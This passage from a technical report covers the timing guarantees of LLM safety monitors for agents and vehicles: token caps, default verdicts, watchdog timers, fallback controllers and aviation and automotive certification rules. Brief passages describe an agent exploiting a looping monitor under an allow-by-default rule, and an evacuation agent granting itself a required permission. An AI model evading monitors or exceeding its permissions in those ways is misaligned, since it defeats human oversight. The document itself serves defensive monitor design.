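Some existing monitors correctly give their verdict before their explanation but can't revise it afterward. *RealGuard* reports that two monitors with 8 billion parameters gave a label after 34 to 38 ms and then spent more than a second on an explanation. Having them choose a label again after the explanation would make the explanation useful optional work. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production monitor that would work as the mandatory part alone. It limits the prompt length and answers in one token, with a median time of 19 to 25 ms, though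 one call in ten took at least 57 to 61 ms. None of these measured times is a guaranteed upper bound.

*TimelyLLM* (Ling, Chen and Zhong, 2024) applies a related idea to LLMs that write plans for robots. Its server sends the first executable command as soon as it is complete, then pauses generating the rest of the plan while the robot moves so that it can serve more urgent requests. The soft deadline for the first command is 1 second for normal tasks and 200 ms for urgent ones.

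Pausing a request takes little time because the server keeps its KV cache. In one example, restoring the cache from CPU memory took 9.5 ms, while repeating the prefill would have taken 133 ms. A server for monitors could likewise pause one request's reasoning whenever another request needs its quick first verdict. A robot can safely start on the first command only if the rest of the plan won't contradict it, but a monitor's second verdict may reverse its first.

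### What reasoning adds to a monitor

The optional part is worth running only if it improves the verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a monitor with 8 billion parameters. Before deciding, ARBITER writes a case for the prompt being safe, a case for it being unsafe, and a comparison of the two, with budgets of 24, 24 and 40 tokens respectively. It then names the winning side, where the program accepts only "safe" or "unsafe", and writes a label with an explanation.

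On 500 prompts, ARBITER took an average of 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 seconds for a version without reasoning. The paper also gives F1 scores for a version without reasoning, though it doesn't say whether this is the version it timed. Each cell shows the score without reasoning and then ARBITER's:

| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
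|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 83.9 → 87.1 | 82.8 → 84.4 | 71.5 → 71.9 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.7 → 81.9 | 88.0 → 88.9 | 71.9 → 68.8 |
| ToxicChat | 73.7 → 80.1 | 70.3 → 73.9 | 81.3 → 82.2 |

With reasoning, execution takes ten times as long and the score rises by an average of 1.5 points, with one gain of more than 6 points and one loss of 3. Some of the average gain may come from training instead, because Islam and colleagues also changed the training method to give more weight to the final label, and they didn't report results for that method without reasoning. With ordinary training, the model that argued both sides scored lower than the one without reasoning in eight of the nine comparisons.

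ARBITER's fixed structure is still useful for timing. The winning side matched the final label in 99.5% of a sample of 200 prompts, so a program could take the winner as the verdict and skip the explanation. The output would then contain 88 reasoning tokens, the winner and a few fixed headings.

Studies that vary the amount of reasoning also find that a small amount provides most of the benefit. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), monitors took an average of 19 ms without reasoning and about 26 ms (35% more) with reasoning limited to one sentence. Unrestricted reasoning took about 51 ms (171% more than no reasoning) and brought little extra benefit.

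Sai and colleagues varied the number of reasoning steps in their monitor, which reasons in internal numerical states. Increasing the steps from zero to six raised F1 from 80.9 to 83.8 and the time per verdict from 236 to 342 ms. The monitor was trained with six steps, so one trained with fewer might lose less F1 when the steps are cut. The program sets the number of steps, so the limit is enforced. RealGuard can stop early when the model signals that it has finished, but it also has a fixed maximum. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) applies reasoning in internal states to arguing both sides, and reports accuracy similar to that of a teacher model that writes out its reasoning.

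Good training can also make reasoning unnecessary. In the *RealGuard* comparison, Qwen3Guard-Gen with 8 billion parameters averaged an F1 of 84.5 in 64 ms without reasoning, under the more favourable of two ways to count its labels. GuardReasoner, a monitor of the same size that writes out its reasoning, scored 84.0 in 792 ms. But these tests mostly involve single prompts and replies, and reasoning may matter more for a monitor that judges a long series of an agent's actions.

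### Whether cut-offs fall on the hardest cases

Even a low cut-off rate could do harm if the verdicts lost are the ones that matter most. Critics of token caps can argue that they are, because hard cases need the most reasoning, but the evidence only partly supports this.

Models hit the cap more often on harder kinds of task. Twist and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens and found that their models rarely ran out on simple programming exercises, but several often did on competition problems. Muennighoff and colleagues found that accuracy went up when they kept only short answers to contest problems. They suspect that the model writes less when it is on the right track from the start, and more when it has to go back and correct mistakes.

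But 94% of the answers that ran out of tokens in the study by Twist and colleagues contained a repetition loop, so most of them weren't making progress on a hard problem. One model ran out on 28% of the simple exercises, while the largest Qwen model almost never did. Some models also often ran out on a task that only required finding an input that would make a short function return a given result. Cut-offs at a high cap therefore depend on the model's weaknesses as well as on the difficulty of the case. This fits the weak link with difficulty that Oladri and colleagues found.

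A tight cap would cut off a lot of ordinary reasoning, since 99% of the answers that took more than 16,000 tokens but still finished contained no detected loop. In Verma's tests, most answers to school mathematics problems hit a cap of 256 tokens, and nearly all would have finished within 512. Similarly, many of the answers cut off by a monitor's two-second deadline would have needed only slightly more time, and a forced answer would often be right.

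All of this evidence comes from mathematics, science and programming. Operators of a monitor need to know whether harmful actions hit the cap more often than harmless ones. Harmful actions aren't necessarily harder to judge, since an obvious attack may need no reasoning and a harmless but unusual command may need a lot. Operators can find out by rerunning the cut-off cases later without a deadline and counting the violations.

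### What an unfinished verdict should count as

If a monitor makes one million checks a day and 0.1% of them end without a verdict, the system has to apply a default to 1,000 actions a day. Those actions all go ahead unchecked if the default is to allow them, and all stop if the default is to block them.

How serious this is depends on how many of the unchecked actions are harmful. Suppose 100 of the million actions are harmful. If harmful actions hit the cap as often as others, one goes unchecked every ten days. If they hit it a hundred times as often, ten go unchecked every day.

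A quick first verdict offers a third option. If it did as well on the cut-off cases as the first stage of Anthropic's monitor, with 8.5% false alarms and 6.6% misses, the daily totals would be:

| Default | Harmful actions allowed, even cut-offs | Harmful actions allowed, uneven cut-offs | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Block | 0 | 0 | about 1,000 |
| Use the quick verdict | 0.007 | 0.7 | about 85 |

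The quick verdict would probably do worse than this, because cases that need long reasoning are likely to be harder than average. But it would have to be very poor to do worse than a fixed default on both counts.

If blocking stops 1,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one, the reviews take 33 hours of work a day. An agent that needs 500 checks to finish a task has a 39% chance of at least one needless stop. Operators may therefore be tempted to switch the default from blocking to allowing.

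However, if the default is to allow, an agent that finds a text that reliably makes the monitor loop can get any action through by including that text. The average cut-off rate of 0.1% doesn't apply to such an agent. If the default is to block, the same trick only stops the agent's own work, unless it also slows down checks on other agents. Blocking is therefore the safer default for actions that can wait, such as shell commands. A moving vehicle can't simply stop acting, so it needs a prepared fallback action.

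The system can also pass unfinished cases to a person or a slower monitor. The action either goes ahead or doesn't while the case is waiting, so escalation still needs one of the two defaults. *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026) trains a model to abstain when a problem isn't worth more reasoning. A monitor with this ability could escalate early and save the rest of its budget. But abstaining is a learned behavior that may fail, so the program still needs a rule for a missing verdict.

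Programmers can also set a default by accident. If the software blocks an action only when the output contains the word "block", it allows the action when the verdict is cut short, unless the unfinished reasoning happens to contain that word. Verma scored one fixed set of answers with three rules for finding the result in the text, and the measured accuracy ranged from 55% to 90%. A monitor's software should accept a verdict only in the expected place and format, and treat anything else as a missing verdict.

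## Watchdog timers and fallback actions

A rule for missing verdicts helps only if some program is still running to apply it. If the graphics driver freezes, the code that counts tokens may freeze too. Engineers guard against this with a watchdog timer, an independent timer that triggers a preset action unless a reset signal arrives in time. The system then reacts by a known time whether or not the LLM has finished, as long as the preset action is simple enough that its execution time can be bounded.

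### How a watchdog works

In most embedded systems, the timer runs all the time and the watched program has to reset it at regular intervals. For an LLM monitor, engineers could tie it to each verdict:

1. When an action arrives for checking, the timer starts to count down from 2 seconds.
2. If the monitor returns a verdict in time, its program sends the reset signal, and the timer stops until the next action arrives.
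3. If the timer reaches zero first, the watchdog triggers the fallback action, for example by applying the brakes.

CentOS's *Watchdogs*, a guide for car software, describes the preset action as an attempt to restore the system to a working state. This often means a restart, which isn't enough for an LLM monitor. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 GB. Loading it from a disk that reads 2 GB per second takes 8 seconds, and the system has no monitor during that time. The watchdog therefore has to start the fallback action before it restarts the monitor.

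The timer should also run on separate hardware so that it can still respond if the main computer freezes. A timer inside the monitor's own program may stop when the computer does.

In 1994 the software of Clementine, an American lunar probe, hung while the thrusters were firing, and the probe used up its fuel. According to Jack Ganssle's *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, the software team had not used the watchdog timer and later wished they had, though they thought a simple one might have missed the fault. When the software of the Mars probe Pathfinder also hung, a watchdog saved the mission, and engineers on Earth then found the bug and uploaded new code.

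A watchdog can fail too, for instance through a design error or a lost network connection, as *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) warns. Engineers can make many such failures harmless by having the fallback start whenever the watchdog's signal stops. For example, if a spring applies the brake unless a steady signal holds it off, the brake also engages when the watchdog loses power or someone cuts the cable.

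### What a reset proves

A watchdog timer reset proves only that the program reached the line of code that sends it. If a programmer puts that line inside the token loop, a model that repeats itself forever resets the timer after every token, and the watchdog never triggers. If the line comes after the verdict, the watchdog enforces the deadline, but a wrong verdict still resets the timer.

An engineer can use both signals by giving each its own timer. Once decoding has begun, a model that takes 0.01 seconds per token can send a sign of life every ten tokens, or every 0.1 seconds. A timer set to 0.3 seconds then detects a crashed GPU much sooner than the 2-second timer for the verdict. More frequent signals detect failures earlier but take up more computing time.

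A simple watchdog detects a complete hang but doesn't detect whether individual tasks take as long as they should, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*. A windowed watchdog accepts a reset only within a set period, so it also catches resets that come too early. If a monitor needs at least 0.1 seconds to read its prompt, the model can't have produced a verdict that arrives after 0.005 seconds. The program may have failed to reach the model and returned "allow" by mistake. A watchdog with a window from 0.1 to 2 seconds would treat the early verdict as a fault.

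An operator could check whether the monitor's verdicts are correct by regularly submitting actions that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless and treating a wrong answer as a fault. A monitor that passes these tests can still misjudge a real action.

### Choosing the timeout

Car engineers call the time from a fault to the danger it causes, if nothing reacts, the fault-tolerant time interval. The whole reaction has to fit inside it:

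detection + switching + fallback ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

Detection is the time until the watchdog triggers. Switching is the time to hand control to the fallback, and the last term is the time the fallback needs to make the system safe. The monitor may fail immediately after the timer starts, so the full timeout counts as detection time. The longest allowable timeout is therefore the interval minus the switching and fallback times.

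Suppose a machine becomes dangerous 2.5 seconds after a fault, switching takes 0.05 seconds and the fallback takes 0.3 seconds. With a timeout of 2 seconds, the reaction takes

2 + 0.05 + 0.3 = 2.35 seconds

This leaves a margin of 0.15 seconds, and the timeout could be at most 2.15 seconds. Small mistakes in the design can use up the margin:

| Design | Longest detection time (s) | Total (s) | Within 2.5 s? |
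|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 2.00 | 2.35 | Yes |
| The program reads the timer only every 0.2 s | 2.20 | 2.55 | No |
| The watchdog's clock runs 10% slow | 2.22 | 2.57 | No |
| The timer starts after the request has waited 1 s in the queue | 3.00 | 3.35 | No |

The 2.5 seconds also have to start when the danger begins. If a pedestrian steps onto the road and the sensors need 0.2 seconds to report it, only 2.3 seconds remain when the request arrives, and even the planned design is too slow.

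In Compliance Magazine reports that engineers typically choose a maximum reset interval that covers the longest task or matches the fault-tolerant time interval, plus some margin. For a monitor with a hard deadline, a timeout as long as the fault-tolerant time interval would leave no time for the fallback. A timeout can also be too short. The illustrative monitor from earlier takes 1.54 seconds for a typical verdict, so a timeout of 1.5 seconds would trigger the fallback most of the time.

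Engineers can also write a watchdog as a rule for a program that monitors streams of events. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) gives an example in the language RTLola, in which a condition must hold t seconds after an event. The event creates a timer that fires once, t seconds later. The program then checks the condition, raises an alarm if it doesn't hold, and deletes the timer.

For an LLM monitor, the watchdog timer starts when an action arrives, and a verdict must exist before it expires. If several actions can be waiting at once, each needs its own timer, so the request rate also needs a limit. With at most ten requests per second and a timeout of 2 seconds, the program has to manage up to about 20 timers at once.

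### Handing over to a simpler component

A watchdog reacts only to a missing or badly timed signal. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, also covers a component that is on time but steers the system towards danger. It has three parts:

- **A complex controller** performs well, but engineers can't verify it.
- **A simple controller** performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
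- **A decision module** checks the state of the system at regular intervals and hands control to the simple controller while it can still prevent harm.

For a car approaching an obstacle, the simple controller can be a program that brakes. At 20 m/s, with a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. If the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, switching takes 0.05 seconds and the brakes need 0.3 seconds to take hold, the car travels up to 0.45 × 20 = 9 metres before it starts to slow. The module has to switch as soon as it measures a distance of 42.3 metres or less. If the complex controller could accelerate the car between two checks, this switching distance has to be larger.

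This calculation doesn't include the complex controller's execution time, so the car would still stop in time even if the controller contained an LLM that took a minute to answer.

Runtime assurance is the wider family of designs in which a trusted component monitors an untrusted one and can take over from it. *Plan B*, by Khayatian, Mehrabian and colleagues, is a related design method for physical systems that have to stay safe when their software fails to meet its timing requirements. Du and Chan want every LLM output to pass through a safety filter before it reaches the machine. They also call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the central open problem for LLMs in control systems, so an engineer can't assume that a published design comes with a proven handover.

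An LLM monitor can itself be the complex component, with a rule-based monitor as the simple one. Ferrando proposes something similar for monitors that use an LLM to predict events, where the system discards the predictions and returns to conventional monitoring when they are unreliable.

### What the guarantee now covers

With a watchdog timer, engineers can guarantee that the system reacts by a deadline, but not that the LLM returns a verdict or that the verdict is good. In the example with a 2-second timeout, the system has either a verdict within 2 seconds or a completed fallback within 2.35 seconds.

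Even this promise requires bounds on the watchdog, the switch and the fallback. All three can be small programs with fixed loops, which suits static analysis, and engineers can run them on a predictable processor such as Patmos. The bound on the fallback must also include the time its physical action takes, which can vary with conditions. For example, brakes that stop a machine in 0.3 seconds on a dry floor may need longer on a wet one.

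The LLM must not be able to slow the fallback down. If both run on the same chip, the LLM's memory traffic can delay the fallback when the system needs it, so the fallback should have its own processor and memory.

Engineers also need a rule for verdicts that arrive late. Suppose the watchdog triggers the brakes at 2 seconds and the monitor returns "allow" at 2.01 seconds. If the program accepts this verdict, it releases the brakes, and the next late verdict repeats the cycle. It's safer to discard the late verdict and finish the fallback.

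### Deadline handlers in Lingua Franca

Lingua Franca, an open-source language for coordinating programs, has built-in fallbacks. Its programs are made of reactions, pieces of code that run in response to events. Each event has a logical time, such as the moment when a sensor reading was due. A reaction can have a deadline of, say, 10 ms. As *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems* (2023) explains, if the reaction starts more than 10 ms after the event's logical time, the program runs a deadline handler instead.

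The deadline limits when a reaction starts, not when it ends. *Working with Deadlines* (Lee, Akella and Paladino, 2025) explains this choice by noting that it may make no sense to move a machine based on late data and only then discover the delay. To check that an LLM call ends on time, a programmer can put the deadline on a second reaction that runs after the call.

But then the handler also has to wait for the call to finish. If the call takes 20 seconds, a handler with a 2-second deadline starts after 20 seconds. It can still keep a late answer from taking effect, but it starts too late to stop a car. Lee and colleagues suggest watchdogs for detecting missed deadlines early.

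A slow reaction can also delay an unrelated one. In an example by Lee and colleagues, two processing steps take 60 and 10 ms, and each controls its own actuator with a deadline of 50 ms. Both actuators are late, although only the one on the slow branch should be, because the default scheduler finishes both processing steps before it starts either actuator. Splitting the program into separate processes solves the problem. A fallback that must work while an LLM is busy needs at least this much separation.

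### The driving coach

Prahlad, Fan and Kim used deadline handlers in *Agentic Driving Coach*, where an LLM coaches a simulated learner driver. Every 100 ms, the program sends the LLM the car's speed and position, the steering and the direction of the driver's head. The LLM answers with one of three signals (do nothing, warn the driver or take over the controls) and a sentence of advice, capped at 30 tokens. If the LLM misses its deadline, a handler with fixed rules is meant to make the car safe, for instance by braking hard or pulling over.

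The team had set the deadlines to the longest of 300 measured times, from 186 ms for the smallest Llama 3 model to 613 ms for the largest. Some calls still missed them, which triggered the fallback. The team gives three main reasons:

- The rest of the program interfered with the LLM.
- Requests came every 100 ms.
- Answers took longer when the driver's behaviour and the car's speed were changing.

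All three deadlines are longer than 100 ms, so a new request can arrive while the model is still working on the previous one. Test runs that don't reproduce this load can give times that are too short.

The team describes the misses as relatively rare but doesn't count them. By the 3/n rule, 300 runs can at best support an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate. At ten calls per second, that would still allow one fallback every ten seconds on average.

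The fallback itself seems quick enough in the stop-sign scenario, where the car starts at 10 m/s. The simulation assumes 200 ms between the coach's command and the car's response, and emergency braking at 9 m/s². With the longest deadline, the car travels about 8 metres before braking and another 5.6 metres before it stops.

The fastest model, with 1 billion parameters, was the most dangerous because it failed to give correct instructions or commands, and the car didn't stop at the sign. A deadline handler can't correct a wrong answer that arrives in time. With the 70-billion-parameter model, whose deadline was more than three times as long, the car stopped closer to the sign than with the 8-billion-parameter model, and the coach intervened less often.

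### Rule-based monitors as a first check

The coach's stop-sign prompt tells the LLM to take over if the distance is at most 25 metres and the speed is above 2.5 m/s. A few lines of ordinary code could apply this rule in well under a millisecond. Where safety rules are this precise, a rule-based monitor can check them first and leave only the unclear cases to an LLM.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for LLM agents that plan military medical evacuations, and describe it in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*. One rule requires a recent launch authority for a flight. Another keeps casualty records from facilities without permission to see them. The monitor tries out each proposed action on a copy of its world model and allows the action only if it breaks no rule. It also records earlier actions, so it can stop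 a series of steps that are harmless individually but break a rule together.

In 65,000 measurements, a check took 5.2 microseconds on average, and 99% of checks took no more than 13.3 microseconds. The illustrative LLM monitor takes about 300,000 times that average to reach a typical verdict. The check times were measured for a Python program on an ordinary computer and are not WCET bounds. A bound could be derived, however, if the map of places and computers has a maximum size, because the slowest check searches that map for a shortest path and the map's size limits the number of loop iterations.

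In a hardware monitor, the delay before a verdict can be known exactly. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) presents a chip design that runs at 1.25 GHz and takes in one event per clock cycle. The delay depends on the rule being checked. For the rule that every request must get an answer within 50 steps, the time limit adds 50 + 1 steps and the "if … then" adds one more, so the chip gives its verdict after 52 steps, or about 42 nanoseconds at full speed.

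The largest version of the chip handles time limits of up to 256 steps. Engineers could enforce a 2-second deadline by sending it one event every 10 ms. The deadline is then 200 steps long, and the chip reports a violation after 202 steps, or 2.02 seconds. The extra 0.02 seconds count as detection time.

Rules are much worse than LLMs at judging what a text means. The monitor by Kekatos and colleagues checks free text against a fixed list of words, and they acknowledge that an attacker can evade it by paraphrasing. An LLM could judge the meaning of free text instead, subject to a deadline. If it misses the deadline, the system has still enforced the precise rules and uses a default verdict in place of the LLM's.

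A quick check also can't stop actions that bypass it. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could place a record somewhere without going through the location check. Their agent could also grant itself the permission that a rule required. They fixed both problems but say they can't be sure they found every gap.

### The cost of frequent fallbacks

A monitor that returns a verdict every 2 seconds makes 14,400 checks in an eight-hour day. If 0.1% of its verdicts are late, the fallback starts about 14 times a day. That may be tolerable if the fallback delays a shell command, but not if it makes a car brake hard in traffic, where each stop could cause a rear-end collision.

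Even justified interventions can delay a task or prevent its completion. Kekatos and colleagues ran 400 simulated evacuation missions with a planner that didn't know the rules. Without the monitor, the planner delivered the casualty record every time but broke a rule in 77% of missions. With the monitor, it broke no rules but delivered the record in only 85% of missions. The monitor refused at least one action in 308 missions. The planner found a permitted alternative in about 80% of these and gave up in the other 60 missions because no permitted facility was within reach. The median overhead was two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning.

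Fallbacks triggered by late verdicts are a worse trade-off because they also stop harmless actions. A longer timeout makes them rarer, but it must leave enough of the fault-tolerant time interval for the reaction. Reserving server capacity for the monitor, as Tsai's guard does, can reduce waiting without using up that interval.

Frequent fallbacks can also hide a fault that someone should fix. Clementine had been reset 16 times before its final failure, and Ganssle concludes that engineers should treat watchdogs as an integral part of a system instead of a last resort. Restarting an LLM monitor may not help, because a prompt that makes the model repeat itself at temperature zero may well do so again after the restart. The operator should limit retries and keep the prompts that caused timeouts for later study.

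### When there is no safe fallback

Relying on a watchdog timer assumes that the system has a simple fallback action that is safe whenever the monitor might fail. A robot arm in a factory can often stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its fallback has to be another controller that keeps it flying. Inertia keeps a short malfunction from immediately pushing the aircraft out of its safe range, but the backup controller still has to take over within a bounded time.

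Whether a fallback is safe can also depend on the situation. Braking is usually safe on an empty road, but less so on a motorway with a lorry close behind. A drone can hover while it waits for a verdict, but only until its battery runs low. Engineers therefore have to check that the fallback is safe in every state where the watchdog might trigger it, which can be harder than bounding its execution time.

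If the system is in a state with no safe fallback, a watchdog can report that a verdict is late but can't prevent the harm. The designer can keep the system out of such states, for instance by limiting a vehicle's speed so that it can always stop within the distance its sensors cover. If that isn't possible, safety depends on getting the right verdict in time, and the designer shouldn't rely on a component without a useful bound on its response time to provide it.

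### Stopping a software agent

Software agents can usually stop, but stopping can cause harm. If the system halts an agent halfway through moving files between servers, some files may exist in both places and others in neither. The fallback may have to undo the last steps as well as prevent new ones. Holding each action until the monitor's verdict arrives avoids part of this problem, because the agent never starts the unchecked action.

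A stop order also takes time to have an effect. OpenAI gives a time of 35 seconds for its stop system, Control Room, measured from the decision to intervene. This corresponds to the time for switching and fallback, and detection takes additional time. At 0.01 seconds per token, a model could write 3,500 more tokens in those 35 seconds, enough for many commands. Control Room also stops model output if it goes down itself.

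## What aviation and automotive rules accept as timing evidence

Engineers can limit how long a system takes to react by using a token cap, a watchdog and a fallback. The manufacturer then has to show that the evidence satisfies its industry's safety rules. Under the rules for aircraft and cars, manufacturers must address worst-case timing but don't have to prove it mathematically, and they need more evidence the worse a failure would be. An LLM monitor that only advises a pilot could probably meet the timing requirements, but one that has to prevent a crash on its own could not, even under the new rules for AI.

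### Failure rates in aviation

Aviation authorities classify failures by their effect. For large passenger aircraft, American and European guidance gives each class a maximum average probability per flight hour. The class also determines the development assurance level, which sets how thoroughly developers have to check their work.

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Usual level |
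|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major: much less safety margin or much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor: slightly less margin or more work | 10⁻³, as a guide | D |
| No effect on safety | no limit | E |

In addition, no single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure.

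These rates cover all causes of a failure combined. Suppose an aircraft needs ten verdicts per flight hour and any late one could make it crash. Even if nothing else could cause a crash, at most one verdict in ten billion may be late. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 30 billion test runs without a late verdict.

Developers don't normally try to show such a rate for software. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, warns that a software level doesn't imply a failure rate and offers no accepted method for calculating one. Engineers use probabilities for hardware faults because hardware wears out at random. Software fails because of design mistakes, and the same conditions trigger the same mistake again, so engineers rely on the assurance level instead. A probabilistic WCET with an exceedance probability of 10⁻⁹ would not by itself satisfy an authority, even if the statistics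 behind it were sound.

### Worst-case timing in DO-178C

For software at levels A, B and C, DO-178C requires developers to check that the source code is accurate and consistent. This check includes worst-case execution time (WCET), and developers must assess how the compiler and the hardware affect it. They then report the timing margins and how they measured them. If a task has a slot of 10 ms and a WCET of 7 ms, the margin is 3 ms.

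DO-178C doesn't prescribe static analysis. Developers can use measurements or a hybrid method if they convince the certification authority that the result is high enough. This is more flexible than the strict definition of a WCET bound, but it leaves more room for dispute.

Level D does not require this check of the source code. Developers still have to show through tests that the software meets its requirements, including any requirement that advice appear within five seconds.

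A token cap would limit an LLM's generation loop in a way that developers can defend in such a review. A limit on the time for each forward pass on a GPU is harder to defend without a timing model of the chip.

### Guidance on multi-core processors

DO-178C dates from 2011 and doesn't cover programs on different cores that compete for the same memory, as Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems for aircraft computers, points out. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) fill this gap with two nearly identical documents, AMC 20-193 *Use of multi-core processors* (EASA, 2022) and AC 20-193 *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (FAA, 2024). Neither is mandatory, but a manufacturer that prefers another method has to get it approved.

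Under this guidance, the way to determine a program's WCET depends on how well the processor isolates it:

- If the platform guarantees every program its share of time and memory, whatever the other cores do, developers may determine each WCET separately.
- Without such a platform, they may still do so for a program if they show that they have dealt with the interference that could delay it.
- Otherwise they have to determine the WCET by analysis and confirm it by a test on the real processor, with all the software running in its final configuration.

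The FAA trusts tests on the real chip more than simulations, because programs interfere with each other through internal mechanisms that the chip maker keeps secret. For software at levels A and B, developers also have to show that the programs together never need more memory or other resources than the chip has. For an LLM monitor, that would mean reserving memory for the largest possible KV cache.

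The guidance applies if at least one program on the chip is at level A, B or C. If nothing on the chip is above level C, developers don't have to show that the software stays within the chip's resources, or that they can detect and contain failures inside the processor. They can also skip the interference analysis if the safety analysis doesn't call for strict isolation, but then they can't test the programs separately.

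The guidance does not cover two common features: moving programs between cores while they run, and simultaneous multithreading, where one core works on several programs at once. The FAA considers that neither industry nor the authorities know enough about multithreading yet. Manufacturers that want to use either feature must show that the system stays deterministic, which includes repeatably producing its results within a specific time. An LLM server that changes its batch after every forward pass would have trouble meeting this condition.

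A GPU can be exempt from the rules on interference between cores if a CPU core controls it and the two share only an ordinary databus. The exemption doesn't apply if they share memory, as they do in the GB10 chip. Even an exempt GPU needs a credible execution time if the software has to wait for its results.

The FAA also suggests a "safety net" that is independent of the processor and contains the processor's failures, whatever their cause. A watchdog on separate hardware that triggers a simple fallback fits this description. Manufacturers can therefore present the watchdog as an established safety measure instead of asking for an exception for their LLM monitor.

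### ISO 26262 for cars

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which grades hazards by how severe they are, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver can keep control. The grades, called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), run from A to D, the strictest. Components without a safety role need only normal quality management. At ASIL D, the standard's target for random hardware failures is fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour. Like the aviation rules, it sets no such target for software.

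The standard calls for an upper estimate of the execution time, memory and communication capacity that the software needs. Developers choose the method, so a measured time with a well-argued margin can be enough. The system must also react to a fault within the fault-tolerant time interval.

Another requirement is freedom from interference, which means a fault in one component must not make another violate a safety requirement. The timing faults to consider include blocked execution, deadlocks (where programs wait for each other forever) and programs that take more processor time than they should.

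If a navigation assistant built on an LLM shares a chip with an ASIL D brake controller and can delay it, the assistant's developers have to meet ASIL D as well, which is hardly possible for an LLM. They can prevent some delays with fixed time slots, or with a program that stops any task that has used up its time. But these methods control only processor time, not memory traffic, so a separate chip with its own memory is safer.

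ISO 26262 also lets two independent components share a safety requirement. For example, developers can split an ASIL D requirement into two at ASIL B, or into one at ASIL D and one with no rating. An LLM monitor could take the unrated part, but then the other component has to meet the requirement alone.

### New aviation rules for machine learning

These standards assume that developers can trace every piece of code to a written requirement. They can't do this for the weights of a neural network, which come from training data. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares how EASA and the FAA deal with this problem. EASA writes general guidance first and approves applications later, while the FAA learns from individual projects.

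EASA sets out its expectations in concept papers, which aren't binding. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them under their supervision. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept machine learning only below levels A and B, and it will accept only models that learned from labelled examples before entering service. LLMs don't fit this description well because they learn mostly by predicting the next token and often by reinforcement learning.

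Issue 2 requires the manufacturer to check the trained model on the computer that will run it, and a change to that computer requires a new look at the evidence. An LLM service whose provider can replace the hardware without notice would fail this condition. EASA also wants explanations to reach people at the right moment. A monitor that meets the deadline for its verdict but shows the explanation several seconds later could still be too slow for a pilot who needs to know the reason.

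In June, EASA (2026) opened the third issue of its paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with a remote human or none. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the paper's opening chapters, reports that the draft explicitly includes LLMs. The draft would allow off-the-shelf models only under strict limits on how critical their task is.

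EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for rules on AI, on 10 November 2025. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It gives the industry technical guidance in line with the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general standards to each area of aviation.

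In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) summarised the evidence it wants on AI, such as data quality, robustness and human oversight. The summary has no separate requirement on execution time. For a monitor on board an aircraft, execution time is therefore still covered mainly by DO-178C and the multi-core guidance.

EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, and its American counterpart SAE International are writing ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard for machine learning on aircraft. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The standard adds steps for data and training to the existing process, so the software that runs the model still needs the usual timing evidence. Work on the first edition has concentrated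 on models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, so that edition probably won't cover LLMs.

The FAA prefers to start with advisory tools at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Its compact neural network replaces a calculation that needs much more computing power. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence the company must provide for the network. This is a useful precedent for small networks, whose execution time is easy to bound with a tool such as ACETONE, but not for a model that writes text of variable length.

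### ISO/PAS 8800 for cars

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, applies to safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It covers both conventional faults and dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate model output.

The specification helps developers argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It has chapters on safety requirements, data and the design of the system around the AI. It focuses on machine learning in general and, according to ISO, doesn't cover particular methods in detail. It doesn't exclude LLMs, but it gives their developers no specific help, for instance on choosing a token cap. Developers still have to provide the upper estimate of execution time and the evidence on interference that ISO 26262 requires.

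More detailed rules may take a while. Since March 2026, ISO has listed the proposal for general requirements, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, as abandoned.

### The same monitor in three roles

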